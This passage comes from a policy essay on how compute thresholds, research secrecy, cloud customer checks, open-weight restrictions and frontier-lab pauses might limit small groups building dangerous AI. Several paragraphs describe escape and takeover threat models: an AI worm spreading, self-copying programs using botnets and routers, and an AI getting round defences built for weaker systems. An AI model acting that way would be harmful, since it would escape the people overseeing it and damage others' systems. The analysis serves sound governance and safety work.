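If an intelligence explosion came from a sudden insight, the training compute could fall even further below regulatory thresholds. Byrnes expects a small group to train a brain-like AI on ten H100s in a couple of weeks. That would take at most about 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the EU's threshold.

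There may be other rules that outsiders can't assess, because the White House's framework for reviewing leading models, based on an executive order of 2 June, is confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish it. Bills in Congress mostly follow the pattern of existing law. The Frontier Act, for example, would set audit requirements based on a company's revenue and resources, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. The most relevant exception is the planned Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask the government's standards institute to develop ways of finding and controlling AI agents, whoever made them.

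### How a compute threshold wears away

The amount of compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to get from C₀ to C₁ is:

years = log(C₀ ÷ C₁) ÷ log(g)

Suppose a model that could do AI research without help takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The table uses Ho's best guess for software progress, tenfold a year, along with slower and faster rates from the range he considers likely.

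| Software progress per year | Time to 10^25 FLOP ($15 million) | Time to 10^24 FLOP ($1.5 million) | Time to 10^23 FLOP ($150,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 50 times | 7 months | 14 months | 21 months |

At the middle rates, such a model would fall below the EU's threshold in one to two years and come within reach of a small group in three to six. If the best new ideas mainly help large training runs, as the Transformer did, the later steps would take longer.

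The dollar figures assume that the price of computing stays the same. It has been falling, but better AI could push it up. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that if one H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. An increase that large would cancel out about 14 months of software progress at a rate of tenfold a year. It would hurt small groups most, because they rent their chips and have no profitable product to run on them.

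Regulators could lower the threshold as software improves, though not always quickly. A 2025 Senate bill would require government testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and changing that definition would take a joint resolution of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. But if software became ten times more efficient each year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 10^23 after three years to keep covering models of the same ability. At that level, a law meant for a few giant companies would also apply to many university departments and start-ups.

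The alternative to limits on computing is to regulate models' abilities directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers this approach, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, though he hasn't proposed specific thresholds. Ability tests don't go out of date the way computing limits do. But somebody has to hand over the model for testing, so the tests wouldn't help a government find a group it didn't know about.

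### What the delay is worth

A threshold that becomes less effective over time can still give governments time to prepare. The largest developers remain above it because they keep training bigger models, and they will probably be the first to reach a dangerous capability. If they report it while it costs $150 million to produce, governments might have three years before anyone could produce it for $150,000. Governments could use that time to improve the security of model weights, get insecure devices off the internet and decide which cloud customers to check.

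The warning is only as reliable as the reporting, and a company may use a model internally for months before releasing anything. The three years also apply only to training a model from scratch. Open-weight models have trailed the best public ones by roughly two to ten months, depending on the test, so anyone with enough chips to run one could have the ability within a year, unless developers stopped publishing weights first.

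If the ability is AI research, the large developer will also have a head start of months or years in using it. The warning would then be useful mainly if rules or good judgement kept the developer from starting an intelligence explosion of its own.

### Limits on research and publication

Since a good idea can make up for a lack of chips, some people want to control both. The mildest way to control ideas is for researchers to stop publishing the most useful ones, as large companies already do for commercial reasons. This hurts small groups more than large labs, because small groups mostly recombine what others have published, while large labs can rely on their own discoveries.

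Cryptography gives some idea of how long secrecy can last. Mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, worked out public-key encryption between 1970 and 1973 and told almost nobody. American academics published the same basic ideas in 1976 and 1977. GCHQ kept its work secret until the 1990s, but it had exclusive knowledge of the ideas for only a few years, even though few people were working on the problem. Far more people would probably be looking for an important idea in AI.

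Luuk nevertheless argues that keeping secrets and restricting what AI systems can do would be more effective than limiting their intelligence. In his simulations of a purely digital field, an ordinary agent took 8.6 times as long as a very intelligent one to find every improvement. When 10 of the 100 possible improvements needed a slow authorisation, the ordinary agent took only 2.8 times as long. But he also says these protections are weaker in digital work because tests are quick, and AI research is almost entirely digital. The result also assumes that nobody can avoid the authorisation, but a small group working on its own machines would not have to seek it.

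A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes much further. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone who owned a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep it where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only a week to reach 10^22.

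Limits on chips wouldn't stop people from finding better algorithms. Eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of the innovations Barnett studied, and the treaty would let anyone own 16 without monitoring. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

To enforce a ban on research, governments would have to define what is forbidden, and the same methods often improve medical imaging, translation and weapons. Dean and Larsen (2026) faced a smaller version of this problem in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, where they tried to sort the work inside AI companies. They write that research that makes AI more capable is hard to define, even assuming full access to the company's records. Police who suspected a student of doing forbidden research would have much less information.

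Governments would also have to know who was doing such research. They could keep track of well-known experts and protect colleagues who report violations, but the unexpected insight might come from someone who isn't well known. Finding that person would mean monitoring code-sharing sites, private messages and home computers, and most of the people monitored would have done nothing wrong. In the United States, the law would have to survive a free-speech challenge, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects computer source code as speech.

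Science would suffer as well. Researchers outside the large companies need to know how models work to find flaws in them, and others need to repeat their results. If only licensed organisations could do the work, the public would have to trust them. Someone who considers extinction likely might accept all this, but someone who thinks a lone insight is very unlikely to cause disaster has good reason not to.

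A short period of secrecy is also less useful for AI algorithms than for computer security. When someone finds a weakness in a code, delaying publication gives the code's users time to replace it. If someone discovers that a dangerous AI can be built for a thousandth of the expected cost, no comparable fix exists, so secrecy could only postpone the problem.

### Watching chips and cloud customers

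Large quantities of chips are easier to detect than ideas. A cloud company can check its customers' identities and see how many chips they rent, for how long, and how heavily they use them, without reading their data. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs.

Such checks would work best against groups that attempt large training runs. At 40% of peak speed, a thousand H100s would need about ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a cloud company could easily notice a customer that rented them for that long. Thirty-two H100s would need about 25 years, so a group with so few would have to use an existing model or a method that needs far less compute.

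A government that tried to check every customer with 32 chips could have hundreds of thousands to investigate. The world has the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s, enough for 490,000 clusters of 32 but only 1,570 clusters of 10,000. Most of the small clusters would belong to companies, hospitals and universities with ordinary uses for them. A group could also avoid these checks by dividing its work among several cloud companies or buying gaming cards, and a botnet has no customer account to check.

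Much of current chip policy is about China. Amodei supports three American bills in this area, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts, according to Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of leading models and wants democracies to keep their lead in it. Chip controls of this kind could stop a rival state from getting hundreds of thousands of chips but would hardly affect someone who wanted only 32 chips.

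Large companies can be supervised much more closely. Dean and Larsen propose that each company record every job on its chips and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much computing goes to making AI more capable. An outside auditor would check the figures, and the company would describe a random sample of about 30 projects that it had classified as other work. Dean and Larsen think further measures could limit the error in the figures to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat.

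An error of 6% would be small enough to confirm that a company had cut its capabilities research from 66% of its computing to 20%, as in Dean and Larsen's example. But insiders who diverted 1% of the chips could go unnoticed in the totals. The individual records would be more likely to expose them, because every job would need an owner. The remaining risks that Dean and Larsen list include conspiracies that the company's leaders don't know about and the company's use of outside chips that the audit doesn't count. They also let companies omit transcripts for customers who have arranged for their data not to be kept, so auditors couldn't read everything even in the best case.

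### The dispute over open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights helps small groups more than any other common practice in AI does, and the developer can't undo it. Chip limits and identity checks become much less useful once a model that can do research runs on hardware many people own.

Supporters of open release have good arguments too. Outsiders can study the model and test its safety, customers don't depend on a few companies, and defenders can use it on private data. The Toronto team used an open-weight model to show how an AI worm might spread, and the defences it proposed could run on the same kind of model. Keeping every strong model closed would also give the leaders of a few companies even more control over who benefits from AI.

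The companies are cautious about calling for restrictions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a statement in which Anthropic called for action against "industrial-scale distillation operations" but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He discusses the statement alongside Anthropic's concern about cyberattacks and biological attacks. Critics can reasonably point out that action against distillation would also protect Anthropic's business. An American ban on open weights wouldn't stop Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek from releasing them.

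A more limited policy would be to remove a model's safeguards, test whether it can carry out AI research with little help, and withhold its weights only if it can. No open-weight model has yet publicly improved itself over repeated rounds, so most releases could still go ahead. The policy would work only if the main Chinese and American developers accepted the same test. Even a few months' delay would let defenders use a model before attackers could modify it.

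### Whether slowing the large labs helps everyone else

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Clark reproduces in full. They warn that automated research could make AI progress faster than people can understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask for an immediate slowdown.

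*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects a pause but outlines a law based on risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on self-improvement and control over the general pace of development. A company that made a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Diario TI reports that the law would apply only to companies at the frontier.

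One objection is that everyone else would keep making progress. The table shows what would happen to a group with 1/10,000 of a large lab's effective compute if the lab made no progress while the group's software kept improving.

| How long the lab stands still | Remaining gap, software improving 3 times a year | Remaining gap, software improving 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 8,800 times | 7,700 times |
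| 90 days | 7,600 times | 5,700 times |
| Two years | 1,100 times | 100 times |
| Four years | 120 times | none |

A 90-day wait would hardly help such a group, especially since Amodei's proposal would let the lab keep using its older models for research. Anthropic has voluntarily postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, but its smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

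The objection is much stronger for close competitors. The best open-weight model has been two to four months behind the frontier on broad public benchmarks this year, so a complete 90-day halt could eliminate most or all of that lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei has said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and to prevent that he wants limits on chips, better protection against theft and action against distillation.

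However, followers rely on the leaders for models, training data and proven methods, so if the leaders slow down, the followers should slow down too. This is probably the best reply to the objection. It wouldn't apply to a group using a completely different method, such as the one Byrnes expects, because that group would lose little if language models stopped improving.

A long slowdown might also lead researchers who disagreed with it to leave for start-ups that the law didn't cover. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that cuts its capabilities research ends up using 51% of its computing to serve customers, which might make AI agents cheaper for small groups to rent. Amodei says the law must be compulsory because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. By the same reasoning, the law shouldn't exempt a small company that has built an equally dangerous model.

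Other critics doubt that the proposals would restrain even the large companies. Mowshowitz thinks companies could easily manipulate their risk reports, and says they haven't given evaluators the full access they promised because they have trade secrets to protect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. The Texas congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Under a ban, large labs could no longer lawfully start an intelligence explosion, but the government would still have to find anyone who broke the ban.

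Slowing the large labs seems likely to reduce the overall risk from small groups for about the first year. It would give the labs time to secure the models that thieves and insiders might use, and delay the stronger models that everyone else eventually copies. After several years, cheap methods for building dangerous AI could spread so widely that the slowdown no longer limited who had it.

### Preparing society for failures

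Governments could also make society better able to withstand harms that the rules fail to prevent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this approach, which they call resilience, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world gradually, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly, and they are sceptical of predictions of superintelligence.

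Resilience is particularly useful against small actors because nobody has to identify them beforehand. A hospital that keeps offline backups can recover from an attack by a teenager, a state or a program that nobody controls. Faster security updates and better-protected routers would also reduce the number of machines a self-copying program might use. AI can help with this work. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, but few organisations have Anthropic's staff or models.

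These measures cost money but require much less surveillance than a ban on research, and they would be useful even if no intelligence explosion happened. They wouldn't stop a small group from working on a new algorithm in private. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly organisations change, such a group would still need factories, customers and other people's cooperation before its AI could do much in the world, which would give others time to respond. But if software alone could become vastly more capable within weeks, the group's AI might find ways around defences designed for weaker systems.
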